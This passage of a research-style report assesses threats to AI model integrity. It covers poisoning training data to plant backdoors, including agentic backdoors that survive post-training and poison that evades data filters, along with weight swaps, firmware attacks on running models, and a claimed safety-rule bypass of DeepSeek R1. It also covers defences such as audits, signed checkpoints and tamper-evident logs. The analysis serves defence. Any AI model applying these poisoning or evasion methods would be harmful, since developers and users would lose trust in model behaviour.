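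Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German, and when they fine-tuned a safety-trained model to obey harmful requests after a trigger. In the second case, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

Souly and colleagues' largest models, at thirteen billion weights, are small by current standards. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 29 times as many weights and was trained on about 59 times as much text. The experiment therefore does not show that a small number of documents can poison a model of any size, as Banerjee and Aarne take it to suggest. The behaviours tested were also simple and easy to measure, and the pre-trained models never went through realistic post-training. A rival trying to slow a developer down would probably want the developer's model to reason slightly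 worse at everything, which is very different from making it write gibberish after a trigger.

Later experiments suggest that 250 is not a universal threshold. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports fine-tuning models to answer a person called Michael in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the model Qwen3-8B learned this from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400. Near this threshold, with 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect. With 1,500, the effect remained strong in every run, even among 400,000 clean examples. Gemma-3-4b, fine-tuned on a dataset of 30,000 examples, learned nothing from 750 poisoned examples and very little from 1,500, and needed about 3,000 for a strong effect. So the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share once there are enough of them, but how many are enough varies several-fold.

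*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models are easier to poison than smaller ones. The researchers fine-tuned 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights on 5,000 examples each, of which 25 to 100 were harmful. Given the same number of harmful examples, larger models generally learned more of the harmful behaviour. After five passes through the data, this trend was statistically significant for obeying harmful requests and for a political slant, but not for a backdoor that made the model write insecure code (p = 0.129). Among the Gemma-2 models, the larger ones were apparently more resistant, and the backdoor trend became significant only when the researchers left the Gemma-2 models out.

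Although these doses contain few poisoned examples, they make up a large share of the data. The lowest, 0.5%, is about 3,000 times the share of poisoned tokens in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest models. The trend therefore applies more directly to tampering with a fine-tuning dataset than to posting poisoned text on the web. A developer has no reason to expect a bigger model to be safer, but it can't predict from these 24 models how much more vulnerable its next one will be.

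### Whether the poison survives post-training

Post-training might remove poison that a model picked up from the web. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, using models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. They poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data so that a trigger would make the model run an attacker's command on the user's computer. They then put each model through three stages of clean post-training, which taught it to operate a computer by typing commands.

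The backdoor survived. Given 32 attempts at each prompt, the largest model issued the command at least once on 92.7% of prompts when the trigger was a kind of text that could occur naturally in a user's request, and on 10.5% when it was a rare string placed in accompanying material. Both rates were higher in larger models. Without the trigger, the models almost never issued the command.

This strong result required about 500,000 poisoned documents, which is 0.1% of Hu and colleagues' data at the document length they used. If each had the 0.13% chance of inclusion that Graf and colleagues estimated, an outsider would have to poison nearly 400 million pages. With only 2,500 documents and the rare string as the trigger, the attack worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single run. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 longer documents,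 which reliably taught models to write gibberish. That much text was barely enough for a backdoor that had to carry over to a new task and survive post-training.

Graf and colleagues found that clean instruction tuning removed most of the effect of a different kind of poison. They trained models of up to 1.3 billion weights on text favouring one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, this raised the largest model's rate of choosing the favoured company by 19 percentage points. After the tuning, the rise was 2.6 points. Larger models lost more of the bias, with about 40% of the effect remaining in the smallest model and less than 15% in the two largest. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, larger models kept more of the backdoor.

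The two results may be compatible. A general preference can shift whenever post-training changes how a model answers questions, but a reaction to a trigger may survive because clean examples seldom contain the trigger. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports that clean fine-tuning still reduced an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 40% and 49%, and that reinforcement learning afterwards did not remove the rest. Developers shouldn't rely on post-training to clean a model, although it will remove some undetected poison.

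### Poisoning the post-training data

Post-training data mostly comes from a developer's own staff, its contractors and other private sources, so an attacker usually needs access to one of them. But Banerjee and Aarne note that if a developer trains on users' ratings, outsiders can prompt the model to give bad answers and then rate those answers thumbs-up.

An insider can read the filters and design examples to pass them. The datasets are also much smaller, so each example has more influence on the model. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers check this data less carefully than text from the web because they expect attacks to come from outside. They have not measured this, but it is plausible. A company that pays a contractor for expert answers will probably check whether they are correct, but may not consider what else they could teach the model.

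Checking training data may not be enough to catch poisoning. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, had a model with an induced fondness for a subject, such as the United Kingdom, write short answers to everyday questions. They removed every answer in which the fondness showed and trained other models on the rest, but those models still picked it up. The researchers then tested 11 defences applied to the data. The strongest filter was a language model given a description of the attack and the subject it favoured, yet it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which such filters flag clean ones. After training on the filtered data, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom as its favourite in 56% of its answers, compared with 50% when the researchers had instead removed a random tenth of the examples.

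Some defences helped. Having another model rewrite every answer cut a preference for Ronald Reagan in GPT-4.1 mini from 78% to 24%, and a detector trained on real poisoned examples stopped one of the four attacks on that model. Directly questioning the finished model raised suspicion in every test of an openly biased model and in 30% of tests of a clean one. Questioning worked much less well when the bias needed a trigger.

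The attacker also needs to control much of the dataset. In most of these experiments, every example was poisoned. When Draganov and colleagues varied the mixture, success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. This contradicts Souly and colleagues' finding that the absolute number matters, perhaps because clean examples counteract a general preference but not a reaction to a rare trigger. A supplier that provides a whole dataset could meet this requirement, but someone who slips in a few hundred examples could not. Draganov and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would notice the poison, or whether the method could make a model worse at a skill such as programming.

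Their result undermines the idea that a developer can make data safe by reading it. Banerjee and Aarne also cite experiments in which the model infers both the trigger and the unwanted behaviour from patterns across the training examples. Neither appears in any one example, so a reviewer has no single bad document to find.

### What an audit would catch

Even when individual documents are visibly bad, a developer has to come across them. Suppose that 250 poisoned documents lie among 260 million, which at a thousand tokens each would be about as much text as Souly and colleagues' largest models read. Auditors draw n documents at random. The probability that they draw at least one poisoned document is

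P = 1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−n × 250/260,000,000).

| Documents audited | Chance of drawing at least one poisoned document |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 62% |
| 3,100,000 | 95% |

Reviewing a million documents at ten seconds each would take one person about a year and a half of full-time work. Reviewers may also miss poisoned documents in the sample. If they recognise only one in ten, reviewing a million documents gives them a 9% chance of finding a poisoned one, the same as if they reviewed 100,000 and recognised every poisoned one. Even if they find a suspicious document, it may contain nothing that identifies its author.

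Software can read all 260 million documents. Suppose a filter catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag 225 poisoned documents and about 260,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct. An investigator would struggle to review them all, but the developer could delete them and lose only about a thousandth of its data. That would leave 25 poisoned documents, well below the 100 that failed in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Filtering can therefore protect a model without anyone discovering the attack.

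The calculation assumes that the filter can detect this kind of poison. A passage of random tokens is easy to detect. Hu and colleagues found that poison written as ordinary prose, which is harder to filter, also planted stronger backdoors than poison laid out as sample conversations.

### Damage that benchmarks show and damage they miss

A general loss of ability shows up in benchmark scores once it exceeds their usual variation, but a backdoor does not lower them. After pre-training, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models had an average benchmark score of 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

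General degradation is also harder to achieve from outside, because the poisoned text has to compete with a huge amount of clean text about the same skills. The published experiments mostly concern triggers and opinions, so there is little evidence on how much poisoned text it would take. Bowen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Wan and others fine-tuned models with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion weights on data meant to lower their performance on other tasks. Performance fell by about the same amount in the two smaller models and by less in the largest. Three models from one family are too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model more vulnerable to backdoors is also more vulnerable to general damage.

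A saboteur could also make a model fail on only one subject. Graf and colleagues mention poisoning a model so that it responds to certain phrases with nonsense, which would make it useless for that subject but leave it normal elsewhere. If customers ask about the subject and the developer doesn't test it, the developer learns of the damage only from complaints after release. The product has then failed, but the developer can reproduce the problem, which is still better than having a backdoor that nobody has triggered.

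Monitoring after training catches some of this corruption, but it works best against harms its designers anticipated. When Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models through OpenAI's own service, the company's checks disabled versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini that had learned to obey harmful requests. The checks did not stop a version of GPT-4o that had acquired an extreme political slant.

### Altering or replacing the weights

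An attacker who can write to the developer's checkpoint storage can damage the model directly by setting some weights to zero or adding random noise. Banerjee and Aarne consider this a lesser threat than data poisoning because it is easy to detect. In a model with 375 billion weights, setting 1% of them to zero leaves 3.75 billion zeros that a short program can count. Noise makes the loss jump, which the developer can detect by comparing the new loss with the values recorded at earlier checkpoints.

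This holds for crude damage, but a more careful attacker could briefly fine-tune a copy of the model on poisoned examples and save the result over the original. The altered model could have no unusual zeros and nearly the same loss. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about this kind of attack, the model swap, in which the attacker replaces the developer's weights with a poisoned model trained elsewhere. Benchmarks might not reveal the swap, for the same reason they miss other backdoors.

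A swap still leaves a clearer trace than poisoned data, because the developer can check whether the weights file has changed. A cryptographic checksum is a short value calculated from every byte of a file, and changing a single weight changes it. If the checksum differs from the one recorded when training ended, the file has changed since then. A storage system that reads 5 gigabytes a second can read a 758-gigabyte model for this check in about two and a half minutes. The check can't detect data poisoning, because the poisoned weights are exactly what the training software produced and nobody has a correct version to compare them with.

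An attacker who can change both the weights and the stored checksum can make the altered weights pass the check, so developers need signed checkpoints and data records that no single account can rewrite. A checksum also can't detect tampering in the middle of a training run, because training changes the weights at every step. To check for that, the developer has to repeat part of the run from an earlier checkpoint. Tampering through the server's hardware can also change the weights in memory after the file has passed inspection.

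Changing a stored file also requires an account, a login and a write to a particular machine, each of which may leave a log entry. Someone who posted a comment on a public website two years earlier leaves only the comment on the developer's systems.

### Was DeepSeek R1 poisoned through public code?

Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks on the integrity of AI models are already happening, and give one example. In 2025, they say, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, by placing text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training. The text allegedly let users get past the model's safety rules.

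Banerjee and Aarne's only source for this is Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post co-written by Pliny, the person who says he did it. They cite no independent confirmation. DeepSeek has published R1's weights but not its training data, so outsiders can't check whether the text was in it.

Planted text can also affect a model that was not trained on it. Many chatbots search the web while answering and may follow instructions in a page they retrieve, which is known as prompt injection. Pliny described doing this to another Chinese model, Qwen 2.5-Max. According to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, he said the model's search tool had fetched text he had placed online months before. Some observers called that data poisoning too, although by his account it was prompt injection. A prompt can also defeat a model's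 safety rules because the rules are weak, even if the model has never seen similar text.

Testers could separate these explanations by running R1's published weights offline, where it can't search, and comparing the planted phrases with similar ones that nobody had posted. If only the planted phrases worked, and they failed on a model trained before Pliny posted them, the case for poisoning would be fairly strong. The evidence that Banerjee and Aarne cite makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it, so a developer shouldn't count it when estimating how often such attacks succeed. Even if the claim is true, the attacker was a researcher who announced what he had done, and he wanted to get around R1's safety rules, not make R1 a worse model.

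## How chips, software and data centres can be disrupted

An attacker can spoil a model's answers by tampering with the machines that run it, without touching its training data or stored files. Training is also vulnerable, because it depends on thousands of servers, software that outsiders wrote, and a building that supplies power and cooling.

### Firmware and server-management hardware

A server contains several small computers besides its main processor. The baseboard management controller (BMC) lets staff restart the server or reinstall its software remotely. A data processing unit (DPU) handles network traffic and encryption for the main processor. Each runs its own firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls a device.

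In October 2026 the American security firm Eclypsium showed that an intruder could use this equipment to change a running model's answers. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, described two of the demonstrations. In one, the researchers remotely altered the model's weights so that it gave a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In the other, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital. The attack took less than a minute, and the user would not have noticed it.

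The method relies on direct memory access, which lets a device such as a DPU read and write the server's memory without going through the main processor. A running model's weights are in memory, so an intruder who controls the DPU can overwrite them. The file on disk doesn't change, so its checksum still matches.

A small change to the weights can have a large effect. The model gives each possible next token i a score sᵢ and turns the scores into probabilities:

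pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ).

Suppose the model can answer only "yes" or "no" and gives "yes" a probability of 10%. Adding 3 to the score for "yes" multiplies its odds by e³, or about 20, and raises its probability to 69%. The attacker has to find weights that change this score without visibly disturbing anything else.

According to Scripps News, the attacker also generally needs to be on a network that reaches the DPU or the BMC, and certain security settings have to be off. Eclypsium thinks states such as China, Russia and the United States could meet these conditions.

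Nvidia, which made the platform used in the demonstration, had worked with Eclypsium on the research (Garland, 2026, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*). Its spokesperson nevertheless called the scenarios hypothetical, said they contained nothing new to the industry, and pointed out that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Nvidia did not dispute that the attack works on an unprotected server. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two independent experts who reviewed the findings for CNN, agreed that the method was fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks, but saw no reason to doubt the results. These outside reviews are useful because Eclypsium sells firmware security and has a commercial interest in the subject.

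Nvidia's answer is reassuring only to the extent that operators have switched the protections on. Schneier's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* describes a different attack that also fails if the server restricts which parts of memory a device can reach, and notes that this restriction is off by default in the server's start-up settings. An operator who never changed the default might be exposed without having made an obvious mistake.

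Breaking into the management hardware also looks feasible for a skilled attacker. In the conference talk *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov showed how to bypass the check that should stop one of Nvidia's DPUs from starting with altered firmware, and then used the DPU to attack the host server's memory. A security team at Nvidia examined the firmware of a BMC common in modern data centres, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote nine working exploits. One of the weaknesses had been public since 2013. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that in June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added a BMC flaw for the first time to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. None of this shows that anyone has altered a model through management hardware outside a laboratory.

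If a model were subtly altered, its operator would still see a healthy server and fluent answers. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) quotes Eclypsium's example of a model that becomes more likely to write one kind of insecure code. Users would probably take this for an ordinary mistake. Scripps News describes a case from spring 2026 in which a chatbot falsely told a US military analyst that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components, and the military almost boarded the ship. Nobody has suggested that the chatbot had been hacked.

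Reloading the model from a clean file would undo changes made to its weights only in memory, so the harm might last hours or weeks, depending on how often the operator restarts the model. Malicious firmware could last much longer. Eclypsium says that code planted in a BMC can survive when the operating system is reinstalled, and that code could then alter the weights again. The October demonstrations involved models that were answering questions. If a weight were altered during training, later steps might correct it, or the software might save the damage in the next checkpoint.

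Attackers can also corrupt memory without controlling a management device. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip from 0 to 1 or back. A single flip can ruin one of a model's weights, for example by turning 0.5 into 32,768 in a common 16-bit format. Tom's Hardware's *New Rowhammer attack silently corrupts AI models on GDDR6 Nvidia cards* reports that researchers cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1% in this way. The attacker's program only had to share a graphics processor with the model.

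An operator who tests the model will notice an accuracy of 0.1%, but may blame a faulty memory chip. The researchers used a workstation card, the RTX A6000. The H200 processors in the K2 Team's servers have a different type of memory, so the result doesn't show that a large training cluster is equally vulnerable. A few bit flips in less important weights might do too little damage to notice, and would look like silent data corruption, in which hardware gives a wrong result without reporting an error. Some buyers may also receive bad hardware from the start. *AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) lists counterfeit chips among the threats to AI systems.

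### Software packages and training code

Developers write only part of the software they use to train models. The rest comes from public packages, which often install further packages automatically. Anyone who takes over one of these packages can run code on every machine that installs it.

In December 2022, the maintainers of PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks, warned that someone had uploaded a malicious package under the same name as one of PyTorch's own components. For about five days, users who installed the experimental nightly version on Linux could receive the false package, which collected information from their computers and sent it out. The stable version was not affected. The package was built to steal information, but code running in the same place could have altered a training job.

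A saboteur with this access wouldn't have to make anything crash. Training software often splits a batch that is too large for the chips into several pieces and combines the results. If piece k contains nₖ tokens with a total loss of Sₖ, the correct average is

(S₁ + S₂ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + …).

Faulty code might instead average the loss within each piece and then average the results. Suppose one piece has 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.8 and another has 100 tokens with an average loss of 2.0. The correct figure is 0.91, but the faulty code gives 1.40 because it counts each token in the short piece ten times as heavily as each token in the long one. The model still learns, but from a distorted mixture of examples. In October 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts and maintains open AI software, corrected an accidental error of this kind in its Transformers library.

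The operator would see a loss curve that falls normally but ends a little too high, and might blame the data or an over-optimistic forecast. The fault could last for the whole run and carry over into the next, since developers reuse their code.

Other faults waste time without affecting what the model learns. Because the chips work in step, the whole cluster waits for the slowest server. If one server in a cluster of 10,000 chips runs at 90% of its normal speed, a 90-day run can take up to 100 days, and the developer pays for as many as 2.4 million extra chip-hours. Engineers can find the slow server by comparing the servers' timings. If someone has slowed the shared code instead, every server is equally slow and this comparison doesn't reveal the problem. The operator would see fewer tokens processed per second and might suspect an inefficient update. Without a reliable record of how fast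 the cluster should run, the operator could easily accept the lower speed as normal.

Attackers can also interfere with the tools that monitor chips. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter, an Nvidia program that reports the temperature, workload, power use and errors of graphics processors. An attacker could crash the program without a password, which would leave the operator unable to see the chips' condition. The attack could also slow down training on the same server. The operator would probably notice that the readings had stopped, but may just restart the program, because monitoring software also crashes for innocent reasons.

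The security firm Lava, which discovered the flaw, scanned the internet between March and May 2026 and found more than 2,000 servers with this program open to anyone. The servers belonged to nearly 300 organisations and exposed data on over 12,000 graphics processors worth an estimated $100 million. About a quarter of the servers also exposed the functions an attacker could use to cause the crash. Even without crashing anything, outsiders could see which chips a server contained, how busy they were and whether they were already producing errors. A saboteur could use that information to choose a target, such as a machine already producing errors, whose failure would arouse little suspicion. Nvidia published a security bulletin in July.

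### Power, cooling and building controls

Computers also control the pumps, valves, circuit breakers and backup supplies in a data centre. Engineers call these control systems operational technology, to distinguish them from the information technology in the racks. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) warns that operators are exposing more of this equipment to attack by connecting it to the internet for remote coordination. Such coordination lets a site help the electricity grid, for example by reducing its demand when power lines are overloaded.

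A brief power cut does little damage to a training run. With checkpoints as frequent as the K2 Team's, a sudden stop would lose at most about 250 of 450,000 steps, plus the time needed to restart. Repeated cuts do more damage, and a daily cut that set training back three hours would waste an eighth of the developer's time. The operator would notice each interruption immediately but might spend weeks replacing power supplies before suspecting an attack. An attack that destroyed electrical equipment could stop work until replacements arrived.

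Interference with cooling can be much less obvious. *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), an opinion article in Small Wars Journal by the US Army Reserve captain Scott Pleasants, describes an intruder who falsifies the readings used by the scheduling software. Overheated servers then appear to have little to do, so the software sends them more work. The cooling system has to handle hot spots it was not designed for, while the average figures for the cluster look normal. In a hall of 1,000 racks, for example, ten racks running 15 degrees too hot raise the average temperature by only 0.15 degrees.

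Processors slow down when they get too hot, so the operator would see slow steps and perhaps a run of failures in one part of the hall. A blocked coolant pipe or a failing pump would cause much the same symptoms. The problem could last until somebody took separate measurements at the racks. Months of excess heat might shorten the life of the equipment.

Pleasants bases his argument on an attack by Sandworm, a Russian military hacking unit. In October 2022, Sandworm cut power in Ukraine by using the grid's own control software to trip circuit breakers. The attack shows that a state can turn industrial controls against their owner, but Pleasants cites no case of this happening at an AI data centre. An intruder there would need access to the scheduler or its measurements, which is already a serious breach.

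### Sharing a facility with strangers

Many developers rent servers in buildings shared with other customers, some of whom may be hostile or careless. Lava found 71 servers at the cloud provider Voltage Park with the Nvidia monitoring program open to the internet. Voltage Park confirmed that its customers had set up all of them.

A tenant may also inherit a server that a previous tenant has tampered with. In 2019 Eclypsium described a set of attacks it called Cloudborne, in which one tenant plants code in a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) that remains there when the provider rents the machine to the next. The new tenant would see only a freshly installed server. If the server began to fail, the tenant would probably ask for a replacement, and the provider might return the compromised machine to service.

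Confidential computing is meant to stop even a cloud provider's administrators from reading a model's weights. It keeps the customer's data encrypted in memory and releases the keys only to software that passes a check. But Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* says it doesn't protect against physical attacks, and the customer still has to trust the provider to keep the service running. A provider that wanted to delay a customer could slow or switch off the servers without seeing the model.

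Data centre customers can also disturb the power grid through the electricity they use. *Rented Oscillations* (2026) studies an attacker who rents capacity in shared data centres and synchronises the workloads so that their power demand rises and falls together. Its test rig of 20 servers, drawing about 9 kilowatts in total, imitated the power demand of language-model training. The servers changed their demand within a tenth of a second of one another, and an amplifier connected them to a 73-generator simulation of Saudi Arabia's transmission network.

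The experiment used a network model based on public information, and its servers had ordinary processors because no large enough cluster of graphics processors was available. It therefore falls short of a demonstration on a real grid, but it suggests that an attacker might be able to threaten a rival's electricity supply as a paying customer, without breaking into anything. Grid operators would see the swings in demand quickly, but they might mistake an attack for a coincidence among several legitimate customers, because large training jobs also make demand rise and fall.

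### Why a large site is easy to find and hard to replace

An open attack can destroy a building. Interference with cooling, power controls or supply chains does less damage but leaves less evidence of who was responsible, as Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* points out.

Large AI data centres are conspicuous targets. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026), a study from the University of Maryland and Sandia National Laboratories, models how rival states could build up their own AI resources and degrade each other's. It uses early-2026 data from the research group Epoch AI on eleven large sites, ten in the United States and one in China. The table shows five of these sites, with computing power given as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 processors.

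| Site | H100 equivalents | Power (MW) | Cooling water at full power (litres an hour) | Capital cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 472,000 | 751 | 458,000 | 24.0 |
| Meta, New Albany, Ohio | 476,000 | 614 | 375,000 | 19.6 |
| Microsoft, Fayetteville, Georgia | 437,000 | 506 | 309,000 | 13.8 |
| Alibaba, Zhangjiakou, Hebei | 168,000 | 474 | 289,000 | 15.1 |
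| OpenAI-Oracle, Abilene, Texas | 255,000 | 295 | 180,000 | 8.0 |

Clancy and Naugle estimated the water figures by multiplying each site's power by 0.61 litres per kilowatt-hour, the average for specialised AI data centres, so a site with unusual cooling could use much more or less. They estimate that the Indiana site needs about 585,000 square feet (54,000 square metres) of floor space, and a building of that size with its own heavy power supply is hard to hide.

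Losing one of these data centres would be serious because so much computing power is in so few places. The Indiana and Ohio sites in the table provide almost a third of the computing power of all eleven. A developer can't move the work to just any data centre with free space, because AI racks draw between 30 and 250 kilowatts each, and those above 100 need liquid cooling. Owners of older buildings would have to install that cooling and a stronger power supply. The equipment itself may be scarce, especially for a country under export controls.

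Clancy and Naugle's qualitative model shows which resources depend on one another but doesn't calculate how far an attack would set a country back. A state that destroyed a site's electricity connection might stop work there without damaging the processors, and the owner might recover sooner than if it had lost the processors.

### The attacks in the Gulf

On 1 March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. Clancy and Naugle describe the strikes in the Emirates as deliberate, though they cite no Iranian statement claiming responsibility.

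AWS told customers that the strikes had damaged the buildings and disrupted power, and that the fire suppression systems had then caused water damage. In September the company concluded that it could not restore data and resources held only at two of the sites, according to Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (Council on Foreign Relations, 16 October). Most customers had resumed work in other regions from backups or surviving copies. AWS has promised to replace the damaged equipment.

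Customers lost cloud service and data, but Clancy and Naugle report no loss of AI training capacity. A developer would have lost any checkpoints it kept only at one of the two sites, but with copies elsewhere it could have continued training once it found enough suitable processors.

About a month after the strikes, Iran publicly named American technology companies, including Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, as possible targets in the Gulf. It then threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a $30 billion data centre project linked to OpenAI. No attack on Stargate followed, but by September the Emirates were reportedly reviewing the plan, which originally called for a campus of ten square miles. If the project shrinks or moves, Iran will have reduced future AI capacity without hitting the site, although the earlier strikes and the rising cost of insurance in the region may have mattered as much as the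 threat.

### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex

In early October, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, the Russian internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* identifies the third site as the one in Vladimir. The following week, Ukraine hit a data centre that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. Ukraine did little to hide its role in the Yandex strikes. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy publicly suggested that the strikes had reduced bot activity on social media, which others soon disputed.

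The loss of cloud service was obvious at once. Across Russia, people had trouble sending email, making payments and finding their way around cities.

The loss of AI capacity is harder to measure. Martin says that Yandex's three supercomputers are in the data centres that Ukraine struck. The supercomputers use Nvidia A100 processors, which Russia can't easily replace because of restrictions on American chips. He therefore expects the strikes to set Russian AI back further, but he doesn't say how many processors, if any, they destroyed. A drone can disable a building without destroying every machine inside, and Yandex may be able to move the machines that still work. Sberbank's site was unfinished, so the strike there could only delay future capacity.

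Martin expects little effect on the global AI race, since one Russian university estimates that Russia is already three to five years behind the United States and China. The damage to Yandex may still be severe, because it may have no legal way to replace its processors with equivalents. A leading American company could order new ones, even if it had to wait for them.

Both series of strikes happened during wars, and the threat in the Gulf has continued. In mid-October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the undersea cables that connect them would be targets if fighting resumed.

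## Preparing to resist sabotage and recover from it

Most preparation against sabotage is routine work, such as keeping a second copy of checkpoints somewhere else, which any developer can do even though few can stop a drone. This work limits what one attacker can change or destroy, and it leaves a record the developer can use later to work out what happened.

### Listing what an attacker could change

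The first task is to list everything an attacker could alter to spoil the model. Weights and training data are obvious, but developers may more easily forget the benchmarks, the programs that score answers in reinforcement learning, and the filters that clean the data. Banerjee and Aarne describe an attack in which someone replaces a filter with a less accurate one, which lets poisoned data through without anyone touching the dataset. They suggest regularly testing the filters on samples known to be bad.

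The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises data center operators to keep a current inventory of hardware, software, firmware, network connections and vendors, including the routes vendors use to provide support. For each item, the developer should record who can change it, how anyone would notice a change, and how long it would take to replace.

A list of assets shows which ones nobody is protecting and gives investigators a description of the normal system, but it doesn't stop attacks by itself. Making one mainly takes staff time. The list is most likely to fail by going out of date, because a researcher who sets up a temporary server probably won't add it.

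### Splitting access

The developer then decides who may change each item. Two-person approval hinders both password thieves and disgruntled engineers, and it works best when few people hold the permission. Suppose, for illustration, that each engineer's account independently has a 1% chance per year of coming under hostile control. The table gives the yearly chance that enough accounts are under hostile control to make a change.

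| People with permission | One approval needed | Two approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39% | 9% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.1% |

The figures for two approvals are optimistic, since one phishing campaign can capture several accounts at once.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting leading models against the most capable states, emphasises two-person approval for operations on the most sensitive weights. Software would enforce this rule, for example by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone. The standard would also ban interactive coding in the part of the network that holds the weights, where only tested and signed code could run. This would seriously inconvenience researchers, who could no longer try out a fix directly on the model.

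Each approval records two names and a time, so an investigator knows whom to ask. Waiting for approval also causes delay, which does the most harm in an emergency. When the loss jumps in the middle of the night, engineers want to change settings at once, and many developers will give someone the power to do so alone. If nobody withdraws that power afterwards, the account becomes an ideal target. The most likely failure, though, is that reviewers approve routine changes without reading them.

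Automated accounts need different rules. Training software saves checkpoints throughout a run and can't wait for two people to approve each one, so its account should be able to add files but not change or delete existing ones.

Developers can also watch for warning signs among staff. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in guidance quoted by Thiergart and colleagues, notes that ongoing disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues often precede some kinds of insider crime. ByteDance's account of its intern fits that description. NIST also warns that using personnel records to look for such signs raises significant privacy concerns.

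### Logs that insiders can't rewrite

In the hypothetical case of the altered training setting, whoever changed the setting back also deleted the log entry. A hash chain would have exposed the deletion. It uses a hash function, the kind of calculation that produces a file's checksum. Each log entry comes with a value calculated from that entry and from the previous value:

h_t = H(h_{t−1} ‖ entry_t),

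where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end. If someone edits or deletes entry 500, the stored values from that point on no longer fit the entries.

An attacker who controls the log server can change an entry and recalculate all the later values, producing a false log that is consistent. The developer therefore has to send the latest value regularly to a machine that other people run, or write the log to storage that nobody can overwrite. If the developer sends the value every hour, an attacker can still rewrite the last hour's entries.

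Such a log may deter an employee who was counting on colleagues to blame a bug, though it doesn't block changes. Finding people to read the alerts costs more than storage, which is cheap. The arrangement fails most easily when the administrators who run the training cluster also run the log server.

### What a hash and a signature prove

Hashes can also reveal whether a file has been changed. The widely used function SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same value as the first. An attacker may still replace the recorded hash along with the file.

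A digital signature closes this gap with a pair of keys. The signer calculates a signature s from the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key:

s = Sign(private key, H(file))

Verify(public key, H(file), s) = true or false.

An attacker without the private key can't make a valid signature for an altered file, so the developer has to protect one small key instead of every place where it has recorded a hash.

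A large model consists of many files. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, recommends hashing each file, or even parts of very large files, and signing a single list of the hashes. Computers can then hash the parts simultaneously, and users can verify only the files they need. The group advises developers to sign a model as early as possible, because a signature added only at release would also cover any changes a malicious insider had made since the end of training. It advises users to check the signature just before loading the model.

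Signed checkpoints stop an attacker from quietly swapping or editing stored weights. They also help to date an attack, since any change to a file must have come after the last valid check. The computation takes only a few minutes for a model the size of the largest K2-Horizon. Signing is wasted effort if the developer keeps the private key on the server that the attacker has broken into, or if nobody checks the signatures. The second mistake is easy to make. According to Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification*, one of the company's products checks the hashes of downloaded files automatically, but users have to verify the signature in a separate step.

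An insider may have legitimate access to the signing system. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a partial defense. Each signer, whether a person or a training job, gets a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model, and the system records the signature in a public log. A rogue employee could still sign a bad model, but the company could see the entry if someone was monitoring the log. A developer that doesn't want outsiders to count its checkpoints would need a private log.

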